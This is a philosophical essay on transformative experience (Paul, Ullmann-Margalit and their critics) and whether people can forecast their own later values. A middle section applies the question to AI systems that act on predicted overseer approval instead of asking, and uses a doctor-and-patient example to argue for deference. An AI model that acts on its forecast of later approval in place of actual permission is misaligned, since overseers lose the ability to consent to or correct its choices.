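# Transformative experience and the limits of forecasting one's own future values

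## What a transformative choice is and what forecasting its verdict would involve

A transformative choice is one that may both teach the chooser something she could not have known beforehand and change what she values. Having a first child is the standard example, and emigrating, joining the army and converting to a religion may be others. The American philosopher L. A. Paul gave the idea its current form in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, and researchers in several fields have since taken it up, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Paul pointed out a problem with forecasting in such cases. People often make big decisions by predicting how they will feel about the result, but after a transformative choice they may feel about it in ways they could not have imagined, by standards they did not hold when they chose. A similar difficulty arises for an AI system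 that decides what to do by predicting what the people in charge of it would approve.

Paul's best-known illustration is a choice about whether to become a vampire. In the version she wrote for the Oxford University Press blog, a person gets one chance to accept a painless, permanent bite. Vampires gain new senses, immortal strength and speed, and good looks in any outfit, but they must drink animal blood, avoid sunlight and sleep in a coffin. The person's friends have all become vampires and love it. They would never go back, but they say a mere human could not understand what it is like. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, adds that the bite may have distorted what the friends want. Declining the offer doesn't avoid the difficulty, since the person cannot know what she would be missing.

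Paul thinks that many people face a decision with the same structure as the choice to become a vampire. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) describes someone who is healthy, solvent and undecided about having a child. As parenting guides recommend, she imagines life with a child of her own and life without one, and compares the two. Paul is concerned with what she calls subjective value, the value to a person of living through an outcome, which depends partly on what it is like. It is broader than pleasure, since a parent might put a very high value on a year in which she was exhausted and often miserable. Paul sets aside whether having children is morally right or good for the planet. She claims that nobody can work out the subjective value of these outcomes before having the child, and that a choice based on it is therefore not rational, whichever way it goes.

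### The expected-value rule

A rational choice, in Paul's sense, follows a procedure that Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, a survey of the debate, breaks into four steps. The chooser assigns a value to each possible outcome of one option. She estimates each outcome's probability. She multiplies each value by its probability and adds up the products to get the option's expected value. Then she does the same for every other option and picks the one with the highest expected value.

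In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* the worked example is a $100 bet on a football team. The team has an even chance of winning, and a win brings a profit of $105:

0.5 × 105 + 0.5 × (−100) = 2.5

Not betting is worth nothing, so the rule favours the bet by $2.50.

Suppose the odds stay the same, but the winner gets a sealed box worth *x* dollars instead of the $105. The expected value is now 0.5*x* − 50, which is above zero only if *x* is more than 100. A bettor could know the odds perfectly and still have no idea whether to bet. But she doesn't need to know the exact value of the box. If she knows that half of these boxes are worth $80 and half are worth $140, the average box is worth $110, the bet has an expected value of $5, and she can apply the rule again. Much of the argument over Paul's claim is about whether people facing a transformative choice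 can have well-founded odds on how much the outcome will be worth to them.

More cautious rules do not avoid the problem. The "maximin" rule, for instance, ignores probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Following it means keeping the $100, because losing nothing is better than losing $100. But the rule still requires ranking the outcomes, and Paul's prospective parent cannot say how bad the worst version of parenthood would be for her.

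### New knowledge and new values

Two different things happen to the vampire, and each can happen without the other.

Epistemic transformation is learning what an experience is like when only having it could teach you. It can be quite trivial. In her talk *The Transformative Experience*, Paul (2014) imagines a tourist at breakfast in Thailand choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never tried. Some people call durian the king of fruits, while others compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer. The tourist cannot choose based on which taste she prefers, because she knows only one of them. After one bite of durian she would know which she prefers, and the rest of her life would be unchanged.

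The idea that experience can teach what descriptions cannot goes back to a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary, a scientist, has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour and vision. When she leaves the room and sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson wanted to show that the physical facts are not all the facts. Paul needs only the much weaker claim that Mary, while still in the room, could not know what seeing red would be like, and so could not know whether it would delight or frighten her.

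David Lewis, another American philosopher, agreed that lessons are no substitute for the experience but denied that Mary learns a new fact. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis, 1988) argued that she gains the ability to remember, imagine and recognise the experience. *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (Lewis, 1983) had also listed the ability to predict one's own behaviour by imagining. Someone who has tasted Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, can reliably say whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. This ability matters most for forecasting, and a person who has never tasted Vegemite lacks it. She might still predict correctly without imagining the ice cream, by asking a friend who knows her tastes or consulting a survey of people like her.

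Personal transformation is a change in someone's core preferences, goals or sense of self, and it does not require a new kind of experience. Political outlooks, for example, often shift slowly. A woman who was a radical at twenty may notice at fifty that she has been voting for lower taxes for years, and be unable to name any one experience that changed her mind. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a man who foresees such a change. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, a young Russian socialist from an aristocratic family stands to inherit a fortune and fears that the money will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as no longer existing. Given his family, he presumably has a fair idea of what a rich man's life is like, but he fears that he will come to want it.

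On Paul's account, becoming a parent usually changes both what a person knows and what she values. The new parent feels an attachment whose character depends on the particular child, who does not yet exist when she decides. That attachment then changes what she cares about. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for cases like this, in which new knowledge changes a person's values, so neither the tourist's tasting of durian nor the slow political drift would qualify.

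An experience can be transformative for one person and not for another. Someone who already has a child, for example, has had the relevant kind of experience. Paul grants that some people become parents without changing deeply, but she adds that nobody can be sure beforehand that they will be one of them.

### What "Will she be glad?" can mean

Doubts about whether a person can know she will be glad of a choice may concern what the outcome will be like, what she will value once she is living in it, or which values should decide the matter, her present ones or her future ones.

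In *Transformative Experience*, a review of Paul's book, Krister Bykvist (2015) separated the question of what an experience will be like from the question of whether the chooser will value it. He pointed out that to know whether life as a vampire will be good by her own lights, the chooser only needs to know whether she will like it, not what blood tastes like to a vampire. If she has reasonable odds on liking it, she can use the expected-value rule. Someone can also know what an experience is like without knowing whether she will continue to value it. A surgeon with twenty years in the job knows exactly what operating is like, but may still fail to foresee that she will stop caring about it.

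Even if both forecasts were perfect, the question of which values should decide would remain. In her 2014 talk, Paul imagines a woman who is happily child-free and has no wish to change. All her friends say, and all the research indicates, that if she had a child she would come to rate parenthood far above her present life. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a child-free life counts as 0, and parenthood is worth −40 by her present values and +60 by the values she would hold as a parent. She is certain of both figures. Applying the rule with her present values favors remaining child-free, and applying it with her future values favors having a child, but the rule doesn't specify which values to use. Some philosophers propose giving weight to both present and future selves, while others object to any such trade-off. Bykvist thinks the real problem lies more in this change in people's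 deepest values than in their ignorance of what a new life will feel like.

She makes her present judgment of the outcome before it happens, by the values she holds then, and her later judgment after living with it, by the values she holds by that time. The two can differ for separate reasons. She may have learned something about the outcome ("I had no idea it would be this good"), which would give her earlier self reason to listen. Or her values may have changed ("I care about different things now"), and it is much less clear why her earlier self should give way to that. Real parents probably say both, and may not be able to tell how much of the change is due to each.

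### Asking the overseer and predicting her answer

So far the chooser and the judge have been the same person at different times. When an AI system makes the choice, the judge is its overseer, the person or group whose approval it should seek beforehand.

The simplest arrangement is for the system to ask and wait. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a 2020 paper, describes a mathematical version in which an agent can hand any decision to a human-like mentor, who then picks the action.

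The agent is more likely to hand over to the mentor when the mentor is more likely to do much better. So even an agent that asks must forecast when asking is worthwhile. Current AI models are inconsistent about when to ask. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of 156 invented scenarios for testing when AI agents should ask before acting, found that every model tested stopped to ask the user less often when acting than when judging proposed actions.

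Instead of asking an overseer, an AI system can use predicted approval, which is its own estimate of what the overseer would say. For every available action, such a system might estimate the rating that the overseer would give after thinking at length, and then take the action with the highest estimate. This is practical because people are slow and a busy AI agent may take thousands of actions a day. A limited step away from asking is already in wide use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a change to the AI company's programming agent in which an automated check replaces the user's approval of each action by default on most plans. The check looks for harm and for fit with the request, but does not forecast what the user will think later.

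Accurately predicting that someone will approve of a choice is different from having their permission. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes deference as something an AI system might owe humans even when it believes it knows better than they do what they will later prefer. The paper compares this to a doctor who is confident that a bedridden but alert patient should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. The law requires his consent, and she expects him to refuse. If he does, she has to accept his refusal and may not slip the drug in with his other medicines. Suppose we add to the paper's example that he would have thanked her in the morning. She would then forecast that he will refuse tonight but would approve tomorrow, so "what he would approve of" is ambiguous unless a time is specified.

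For an AI system, the gap could be far longer than a night. Suppose an AI system could release a treatment that halts ageing for everyone. Its overseer has always expected to grow old, and so has everyone she could ask for advice. The system can ask her today whether to release it, or try to predict what she would say after living for a century in the world the treatment had made.

If the system predicts what the overseer would say today, it is predicting her present judgment. That may be hard, but the system can compare its guess with her actual answer. Giving her a month to think and a stack of reports on pensions and population would improve her answer without turning it into a later judgment, because she would still not have lived with the result. Nobody can check a prediction of her later judgment until after the treatment is released, when it is too late to hold it back. There is also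 more than one later judgment to predict, because if the system holds the treatment back, she will grow old in the usual way and form a view of that as well.

Researchers who train AI models face a milder version of the same gap. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. People often give those ratings before they know how things turned out, and the answer itself can influence what they expect. *RLHS* (2025) therefore separates a person's foresight value, which rests on her own prediction of what will follow, from a hindsight value, which rests on a simulation of what follows. In the paper's theoretical analysis, giving raters hindsight generally makes the trained model serve them better. This helps with a shopper who likes a chatbot's recommendation until the product arrives, because what she wanted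 never changed and she was wrong only about whether she would get it. The overseer could likewise learn a good deal about a world without ageing from a simulated century, but she would judge it by the values of someone who still expects to grow old.

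## The case that nobody can know the later judgment in advance

Eight years before Paul's book appeared, the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in *Big Decisions* (2006) that some personal decisions are too big for the ordinary theory of rational choice. She compared that theory to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. *Transformative choice and “Big Decisions”* (Oxford University Press, 2021) gives planning the week's groceries as an example of a middle-sized decision. The shopper knows what she likes and roughly what it costs, so she can weigh her options. Taking one of many identical boxes of corn flakes from a shelf is a small decision, because she has no reason to prefer any of them. Ullmann-Margalit said that people "pick" in small decisions, "opt" in big ones, and choose in the usual sense only in the decisions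 in between.

### Opting, converting and drifting

*Opting*, a 1984–85 version of Ullmann-Margalit's essay, sets four conditions for a big decision. It is likely to transform the chooser's core beliefs and desires. She cannot reverse it without too great a sacrifice, if at all. She knows both of these things and believes she has a real choice between live alternatives. Finally, she keeps the rejected option in mind and may go on measuring her life against it. The examples include King Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved, and a gifted young person who could become either a concert pianist or a mathematician. Ullmann-Margalit left out decisions made in an official role that mainly affect others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war.

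Someone who is converting also knows that her life is about to change, but she feels compelled to change it, and afterwards she usually condemns her old life. Ullmann-Margalit suspected that Tolstoy, who went to live among peasants, was a convert. A person who is drifting knows she is making decisions but doesn't realize that any of them is big. She takes a summer job, stays through the winter, buys a flat nearby, and eventually notices that she has had a career. She may never have asked how she would feel about it later. The person who is opting does ask, but Ullmann-Margalit thought she could not find out the answer in advance.

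Her reasoning starts from what she called a person's "rationality base", the beliefs and desires by which we judge whether an action makes sense for that person. A conscientious woman might gather all the relevant facts and choose whatever best satisfies her present desires, which is as well as anyone could do. But the decision then changes her beliefs and desires, and from then on she judges by a different base.

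Decision theory can handle some changes in a person's beliefs and desires. If a woman learns that her employer is bankrupt, she will expect less salary next month and may be less interested in a new car, and anyone who knew her earlier beliefs and desires could work out these changes. Ullmann-Margalit argued that in opting, too many beliefs and desires change at once, along with the connections between them, for the person to calculate her new outlook from her old one. Ullmann-Margalit compared the change to suddenly seeing two faces in a drawing of a vase, and called the new outlook unknowable.

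She did not conclude that people who opt are irrational, since that would imply they had failed to use a rational method that was available to them. They may still act reasonably, for instance by breaking the decision into smaller steps that they can reverse. This isn't possible with having a child, but a couple can live together before marrying, and an academic can teach abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there.

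The comparison with the drawing describes what a sudden change of outlook might be like, but it does not prove that nobody could predict one. A note to *Big Decisions* describes a man who did. He put off having children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He eventually had a child, became boring in much the way he had expected, and was happy. He may not have foreseen the happiness, but he had correctly predicted his new preferences by watching his friends. Ullmann-Margalit was puzzled about whether he had opted "right", since he would have answered differently before and after the change.

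### Paul's argument, step by step

Paul gives a more specific reason why the chooser is in the dark, which is that only experience can teach her what she needs to know. The argument in her 2015 article on parenthood runs roughly as follows:

1. A woman who has never had a child wants to decide whether to have one by comparing the subjective value of the two lives open to her.
2. The subjective value of each life depends on what living it would be like for her.
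3. Having a first child is unlike any other experience, so she cannot know what it is like until she has one.
4. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot know its subjective value, even approximately.
5. It is not rational for her to use a value that she has no evidence for.
6. The expected-value rule needs at least an approximate value for every relevant outcome.
7. So she cannot rationally decide in this way, whether she ends up having a child or not.

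Paul expects some readers to object that they have looked after plenty of children. She replies that babysitting teaches people how to hold a baby and change a nappy, but not what it is like to carry, give birth to and raise one's own child. It doesn't set off the same hormonal changes either. The philosopher Jane Friedman, in *Epistemically Transformative Experience* (2015), answers that most people nevertheless know a good deal about what parenthood feels like, because they have been exhausted, worried and in love before. They lack only the exact feel of it, and Friedman doubts that this one gap should matter so much.

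Paul thinks what an experience is like matters because so much else depends on it. Even if someone could tell Mary, in her black-and-white room, that seeing red will delight her, she would not know how intense the delight would be. In the same way, a prospective parent doesn't know whether she will care less about her career, love her partner more or less, or be as fond of her cat, because all of this depends on what having the child turns out to be like.

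The fourth step, from not knowing what an experience is like to not knowing how good it is, still looks too quick. Friedman points out that almost nobody has been mauled by a shark, yet people can rationally prefer not to be. No one takes seriously the possibility that some swimmer would find it ecstatic. So ignorance of what an experience is like cannot by itself make its value unknowable. Paul needs to add that parenthood, unlike a mauling, might plausibly turn out much better or much worse than the chooser's current life.

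The fifth step is a demand that many decision theorists do not make. They usually take people's preferences as given and ask only whether those preferences are consistent. Friedman has some sympathy for Paul here. If an ice-cream maker launches flavours called Abracadabra and Zoolander, and someone prefers one without knowing what is in either, something does seem to be wrong with the preference. But Friedman concludes that the trouble comes from Paul's extra requirement, not from decision theory. Paul had made a similar point in *Is our ordinary way of choosing to have children rational?* (2012), where she wrote that the problem is for the ordinary picture of major life choices as rational decisions, and that decision theory can cope if people decide in some other way.

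### Why this is not ordinary risk

Paul compares a prospective parent to someone who plays a lottery without being told what the prize is. An ordinary lottery player also takes a risk, but she knows what she might win. Even if the prospective parent were certain to conceive and have a healthy child, she could not calculate the expected value of becoming a parent, because she would not know how much she would value it.

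Paul uses restaurants to illustrate why maximin and similar rules do not help either. A cautious diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest orders plain steak to avoid bad seafood. At a restaurant with enough Michelin stars, she may risk ordering the octopus. Both policies make sense because she has eaten steak, good seafood and bad seafood before, and can rank them. She cannot do the same for her first taste of Vegemite. Paul argues that splitting the outcome into "Vegemite tastes delicious" and "Vegemite tastes disgusting" does not help, because she would still need to know how delicious or how disgusting.

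But the prospective parent could treat parenthood like the sealed boxes that were worth either $80 or $140, and assign a probability to each value it might have for her. Paul replies in a note that people facing this choice have no reasonable way to narrow down either the possible values or their probabilities. Her conclusion depends heavily on this claim about how much evidence prospective parents have, and the story of Mary does not establish it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, are among those who argue that prospective parents have enough evidence to estimate the value.

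### When the values change as well

So far the prospective parent has been trying to judge parenthood by her present values. Having the child may also change those values, as it would for the child-free woman whose present and future values favored opposite choices. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew says in a blog post, *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory I* (2014), that it would seem irrational for someone like her to consult only her present values. He later built a theory for combining them with future ones.

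Paul argues that real choosers, unlike that woman, often do not know how their values will change. In a passage from her book quoted in Ismael's *Experience, Transformation, and Imagination* (2019), Paul says that a prospective parent cannot forecast "the first-personal nature of the preference changes" ahead of her. Paul thinks the new values grow out of the new experience, so someone who cannot anticipate the experience cannot anticipate the values either. This adds to the first difficulty, because even a woman who knew exactly how it feels to be up with a baby at four in the morning would still have to work out how much she would mind.

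In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) asks readers to suppose that everyone who has had a frontal lobotomy seems content afterwards. Experts could then confidently predict that the next patient will be content too, but this would be no reason to have the operation. She suspects that the vampires' enthusiasm is similar. Such cases are good evidence that a person's later approval can be a poor guide to what she should do now. They don't show that the approval is unpredictable, because the lobotomy example works only if the prediction is right.

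### Authenticity and alienation

Paul also considers whether a prospective parent could decide by statistics instead of by imagining life with a child. She divides parents into the lucky, who are better off than they would have been without children, and the unlucky, who are worse off, and she divides childless people in the same way. If lucky parents far outnumbered unlucky ones, and most childless people were unlucky, a person could decide to have a child on those grounds alone. Paul accepts that this could be rational. But Anne, who has always thought that a child would make her miserable, would have one because of the figures. If the figures ran the other way, Sally, who has always longed for a child, would stay childless because of them. Paul finds both decisions bizarre. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, she says that people do not care about such an impersonal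 decision in the same way as a personal one.

Paul wants big decisions to be authentic as well as rational, and she sees two ways a chooser can become alienated. Anne is alienated from the values that guide her choice, because she acts on a statistic that has nothing to do with what she cares about. Sally could avoid this by ignoring the figures and following her longing, but she would still be alienated from the self who has to live with the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul distinguishes between picturing oneself in a future scene and taking up the point of view of the person who will be there. Sally can picture herself, as she is now, holding a baby, but in Paul's view she cannot see the baby as its mother would.

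Friedman doesn't see what is inauthentic about acting on a deep wish, wherever it came from. Someone may have always wanted a child, or may have started wanting one last week after meeting her nephew. In both cases the wish is hers, even if she never imagined parenthood in any detail. This is a good objection to the idea that an authentic choice must be based on imagining the outcome. It is a weaker defence of Anne, who acts against her own wishes.

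The philosopher Jenann Ismael objects on different grounds. She says that for Sartre and Beauvoir, living authentically meant living on one's own terms rather than out of imposed duty, and did not require knowing who one would become. If it did, hardly anyone would live authentically. She describes a woman who meets a man in a taxi in Chicago and kisses him while he explains that he is moving to Australia. The woman is sure she will never see him again, but she ends up moving there with him, learning to surf and having twins.

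Paul accepts much of this in her 2019 reply. She now says that choosing authentically means choosing while knowing that the choice may change who you are in ways you cannot foresee. A person can meet that standard and still listen to experts, as long as she does not let their forecast of her happiness determine what kind of person she will be.

Many people seem to share the concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 2022 study in which the psychologists Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo described two possible romantic partners, one identified as the better match by a method known to be accurate and another who felt right. Participants strongly favored the second and saw the choice as a matter of authenticity. The study is evidence of how people want to make such choices. It doesn't show that their feelings predict how the relationship will go, and someone could reasonably refuse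 to act on a forecast she knows to be correct.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul's own solution is that the chooser should ask whether she wants to discover who she would become, rather than which life would be better to live through. She can answer this question now because it concerns a desire she already has. The tourist in Thailand can order durian because she likes finding things out. Similarly, a woman may choose to have a child to discover what life as a parent is like, accepting whatever joy and suffering come with it.

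Paul's advice does not automatically favour the new option, and Paul doesn't intend it to. A woman who refuses parenthood may be choosing to keep the life and the self she has, even if she would be happier as a mother. The advice therefore depends entirely on how much the chooser happens to want discovery. Ismael wonders why a rule like "seek new experiences" should count as a rational response to the problem.

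Choosing the familiar option also leads to discoveries. In the parenthood article, Paul herself says that remaining childless has large effects whose value the chooser cannot work out in advance. A woman who decides against children at thirty-two will eventually find out what it is like to be seventy without them. Her next few years will probably resemble the last few, so she will discover less at first than a new mother would, but this advantage is weaker than it seems when the decision is about a whole life.

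The desire for discovery is even less help to the young pianist who might become a mathematician, because both careers would be new. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes this objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and proposes that people approach such changes by aspiring to them. Someone who takes up wine tasting starts with only a vague idea of what she hopes to appreciate, and the idea becomes clearer as she learns. Callard thinks parenthood is often like this too, since many people spend years thinking and reading about it before deciding.

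There is also a problem with the arithmetic. Let *r* be the value that a person places on the discovery, let *v* be the value of everything else about the new experience, and count her present life as 0. The new option is better if

*r* + *v* > 0

so knowing *r* is not enough. With durian this hardly matters. If the fruit could be anything from −5 to +5, a tourist who values the discovery at 6 should order it however it tastes. Being mauled by a shark would also be a discovery, but *v* is so low that no sensible value of *r* could make up for it. In the case of parenthood, Paul holds that the chooser cannot put reasonable limits on *v*. If she is right, then however much the chooser values discovery, it may not be enough. She could decide to ignore *v*, but *v* is what she cared about when she began. She would also be leaving out the child, who has an interest in whether its parents wanted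 more than to satisfy their curiosity.

### What is unknowable, and to whom

"She cannot know how she will judge it" could mean that no evidence of any kind would reveal her later judgment. It could also mean only that she cannot find out by imagining the new life, or that current evidence is too limited.

The comparison with Mary supports the claim about imagination, at least for experiences as new to the chooser as colour is to Mary. Ismael argues that few big decisions involve experiences that new, and that in most of them, such as whether to marry or to move from Tucson to New York, people can partly imagine the new life with effort. Paul is more sceptical than Ismael about how much people can learn this way, and gives the example of telling a veteran that you know what it was like to fight in Vietnam because you have seen a film about it.

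Paul accepts that some evidence can help. In *Becoming a Vampire* she says that people can get information from others' testimony, though it will be incomplete. In her 2019 reply she goes further and accepts that expert advice does, in one sense, supply the missing values. She gives the example of a man blind from birth who is considering an operation that would let him see. Someone could tell him that green will be his favourite colour. He would then know what colour to paint the kitchen, even though he still would not know what green looks like.

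In an even clearer case, from the parenthood article, Paul imagines that the chooser has a perfect physical duplicate who has a child first and then reports how much each outcome is worth. Paul says the chooser could use decision theory with those reports, but adds in a note that even the duplicate probably could not teach the chooser what having a child is like. So, as Bykvist argued, a person can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like, and the fourth step of the argument holds only for people who lack a good enough informant. Paul dismisses the duplicate as science fiction, which is fair as practical advice, but it means the obstacle is a shortage of suitable informants.

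The remaining claim is that the evidence is too thin. The studies Paul cited in 2015 were mixed. In one set of surveys, no group of parents reported greater emotional well-being than people without children, while another study found higher life satisfaction among fathers but not among mothers. Paul allowed that later research might identify the traits of parents who fare well. But she suspected this would be of limited help, because people may need a kind of self-knowledge that comes only with the experience to tell which group they belong to. This is as close as she comes to saying that no evidence would be enough, and she does not argue for it there.

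An argument by the philosopher Sarah Moss could fill the gap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of it, half of all people who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10% of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one does not know that her own chance is 50%, because she may belong in a different reference class (the group whose results we use to predict hers). With transformative experiences, the trait that sets her apart may be one that nobody has thought to record. This is a serious problem for forecasts based on averages, but it shows only that she does not know her chances. She could still make a reasonable estimate and revise it as researchers find out which traits matter.

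The chooser's limits on imagination need not apply to an observer. Mary is limited because she is in the room, and a friend who already has children is outside it. An observer also does not need to know what an experience is like to predict how someone will judge it. A childless midwife who has kept in touch with hundreds of families might be quite good at telling which couples will struggle, and an AI model with more records might be better. Ullmann-Margalit noticed that an informed onlooker may see that a drifting person is at a turning point when she does not see it herself. A note to *Big Decisions* adds that marriage is rare in any one life but very common in the world.

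Observers share some of the chooser's difficulties. They may put her in the wrong reference class. And if Ullmann-Margalit is right that a big decision rearranges a person's values all at once, an observer who starts from the chooser's present values will be no better than she is at working out the new ones. The observer can avoid this problem by looking at similar people who have already made the change, as the man with the boring friends did. That is not possible for the treatment that halts ageing, because nobody has yet lived in the world it would create. A forecaster could study how attitudes to death change between sixty and ninety, but would not know how much of that change would carry over to people who had stopped growing old.

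## The case that testimony and statistics are enough

Several of Paul's critics distinguish what an experience is like from how good it is. Dougherty and colleagues point out that Mary might have a sweet tooth while the man who guards her cell would rather eat something salty, so the same taste can be worth more to one person than to another. If an experience's value can differ in this way even when what it is like stays the same, Mary may be able to find out that she would value an experience without finding out what it is like. She could ask people who have had it, watch how they behave, or reason from similar experiences of her own.

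### The Mystery Closet

To show that asking can be enough, Dougherty and colleagues imagine that a funfair comes to town outside Mary's prison. A flyer advertises a Mystery Closet, where customers undergo an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Thousands of people have gone in, and every one of them has said that they greatly valued it. Entry is free. Mary can reason as follows:

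1. She does not know what the experience in the closet is like, and cannot know until she has it.
2. Everyone who has gone in valued it greatly.
3. She has no reason to think that she differs from all of them.
4. So she has excellent evidence that she would value it greatly too.
5. Going in costs her nothing, so she should go in.

Dougherty and colleagues leave the third step unstated. Paul's argument needs the general claim that nobody can rationally judge the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. One counterexample refutes a general claim, so it does not matter that no such closet exists.

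Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, describes a similar case in which people open a mysterious box and say that it was amazing. As a safeguard, Harman adds that they also seem to be living more fulfilling lives and do not seem deluded. An observer could notice such a change without hearing any testimony. Dougherty and colleagues give the example of a dog racing into the sea after a tennis ball. Anyone can see that the dog is having a good time, though nobody knows what it is like to be a dog.

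In correspondence with Dougherty and colleagues, Paul agreed that Mary can rationally rely on what the closet's customers say, but she worried that people often disagree widely about how good a transformative experience is. This concession moves the dispute from whether testimony can reveal an experience's value to whether people agree enough for it to do so.

Paul's vampires do agree, though, and in *Becoming a Vampire* they had interests and lives much like the chooser's before the bite. Unlike the vampires, the closet's customers presumably keep the tastes they went in with, so Mary can learn from their verdict how well the experience would suit her as she is now. But the vampires' verdict is equally good evidence of how the chooser would judge the experience afterward.

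### Mixed and misleading reports

Reports about real experiences are rarely unanimous. Suppose Mary reads that half of the people who eat durian quite like it and the other half find it slightly nauseating. If we count the mild pleasure as 1 and the mild nausea as −1, the expected value is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

and her choice depends on whether she enjoys a gamble. But her evidence is more likely to be a jumble. In a more realistic version of the case, a guidebook says that many people consider durian a delicacy while a minority find it disgusting, a pen pal raves about it, and her guards say that it is no big deal. Mary does not know whether the majority is 90% or 51%, or how much pleasure a delicacy gives.

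Dougherty and colleagues compare her position to a puzzle by the philosopher Adam Elga. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and a bystander must estimate the probability that the next object will be toothpaste. Some philosophers would give a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. The estimate is hard even though toothpaste is familiar, so Dougherty and colleagues conclude that messy evidence is an ordinary difficulty and that the novelty of an experience doesn't add to it.

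A person can know the value of an experience she has never had, but she lacks the best evidence for it, which is her own memory. Someone deciding whether to eat another slice of pineapple can ignore a guidebook because she remembers the last slice. Someone who has never eaten durian has no such memory to fall back on when other people disagree about it.

Harman herself points out a further weakness in parents' reports. Loving a child makes it reasonable to be glad that the child exists, even if the parent's life would have gone better without the child. A woman who became a mother as a teenager may truthfully say that it was a bad choice and that she would not undo it. Harman advises asking people for their reasons. If a parent says only that she would not be without her son, we learn little about whether parenthood made her better off. We learn more if she has weighed what she gained against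 what she lost. Attachment makes gladness a poor guide to what is best, but it also makes gladness easier to predict, which is almost a help to someone who wants to forecast their later judgments.

Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that people facing a transformative decision can end up glad whichever way they choose, so asking which choice they would approve of afterwards does not yield a single answer. Accurate reports from parents and from childless people would then show someone what to expect but would not settle whether she should have a child.

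Paul also objects that choosing on the basis of such reports is inauthentic, as when Anne has a child because of the statistics, although she has always thought it would make her miserable. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing bizarre in this, because Anne wants a life that satisfies her preferences and has learned that she was wrong about which life would do so. They suggest that authenticity may require people to aim at satisfying their own preferences but does not limit where they get their evidence. This reply is convincing if Anne was only forecasting misery. But if she also disliked the idea of being someone who enjoys parenthood, the statistics would not show that dislike to be mistaken.

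### Reasoning from similar experiences

A prospective parent can usually also draw on her own experience. Harman sometimes felt parental towards her sister, who was seven years younger, and she watched a close friend raise a baby and came to love the baby herself. When she had her own child, loving it felt much as she had imagined. She did not know beforehand whether her pregnancy would be easy or whether the baby would sleep, but she thinks she had a good idea of what each possibility would be like.

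In *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, Krishnamurthy argues that prospective parents can estimate what parenthood will be like because it is a bundle of smaller experiences, such as caring for someone, playing with them and being angry with them. Most people have done all of these with somebody. Krishnamurthy moves Mary from her black-and-white room into a pink one, where she learns a good deal about how she reacts to reddish colours, and thinks that most prospective parents are in a similar position. They can't know exactly what having their own child will be like, but the expected-value rule requires only an estimate.

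Paul could reply that loving one's own child is unlike loving anyone else's. Krishnamurthy answers that every helping of chocolate ice cream is also unique, since nobody has eaten it before on this day, in this weather and in this mood. If such differences ruled out prediction, nobody could rationally decide to eat ice cream.

Paul avoids this result by distinguishing between kinds of experience. In a passage quoted in Randell's *Familiar transformative experiences* (2023), she says that only a new kind of experience is epistemically transformative, not a small variation within a familiar kind. She sorts experiences into kinds in the ordinary, intuitive way, but this leaves open how broad a kind should be. Randell describes a doctor who has spent his career in an emergency department and then arrives there as a patient. His stay is new if the kind is "being in hospital", but familiar if the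 kind is "being cared for".

Someone may also be able to predict her reaction without having felt anything similar. Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, argues that what an experience is like for someone depends on what she is like and on facts about the experience that anyone can learn. "Linking principles" connect these to how she will feel. For instance, Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, are much less likely to enjoy strong flavours. A supertaster who knows this can predict that she will dislike Vegemite without knowing what it tastes like.

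For parenthood, Sharadin cites research linking depression in parents, especially mothers, to emotional and behavioural disorders in their children, and linking those disorders to more stress and lower well-being in the parents. He first concludes that a depressed person has some reason to expect a bad experience, and later that her experience is unlikely to be positive. The evidence supports only the first conclusion, since a group can be more stressed than average and still mostly find parenthood good. Sharadin also predicts only whether the experience will be positive or negative, but a parent's life could be positive and still be worse than the one she gave up.

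Having a child may change who a person is, but Sharadin argues that such changes follow patterns, so facts about her present self can still help predict how she will feel. Adopting a puppy, for example, may make a selfish man a little kinder, but it won't make him a saint. A forecaster can therefore predict what sort of person someone will become, and then how that sort of person will feel. Sharadin accepts that Paul's argument might still hold where a deep change is likely and nobody can form reasonable expectations about its direction, but he doubts that choosing a career or a spouse is generally like this.

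### How far imagination reaches

Other critics think that Paul underestimates imagination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Amy Kind thinks that imagining parenthood differs only in degree from imagining a first evening of babysitting, and that a skilled imaginer can work up gradually from one to the other. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks that we fail to imagine things because some details never occurred to us. For example, most people have never considered that coffee would be cold by the time it reached a giraffe's stomach, but they could have worked it out. People can also trust their imaginations too much, as in Arpaly's example of a family that does not believe a relative's account of her own depression.

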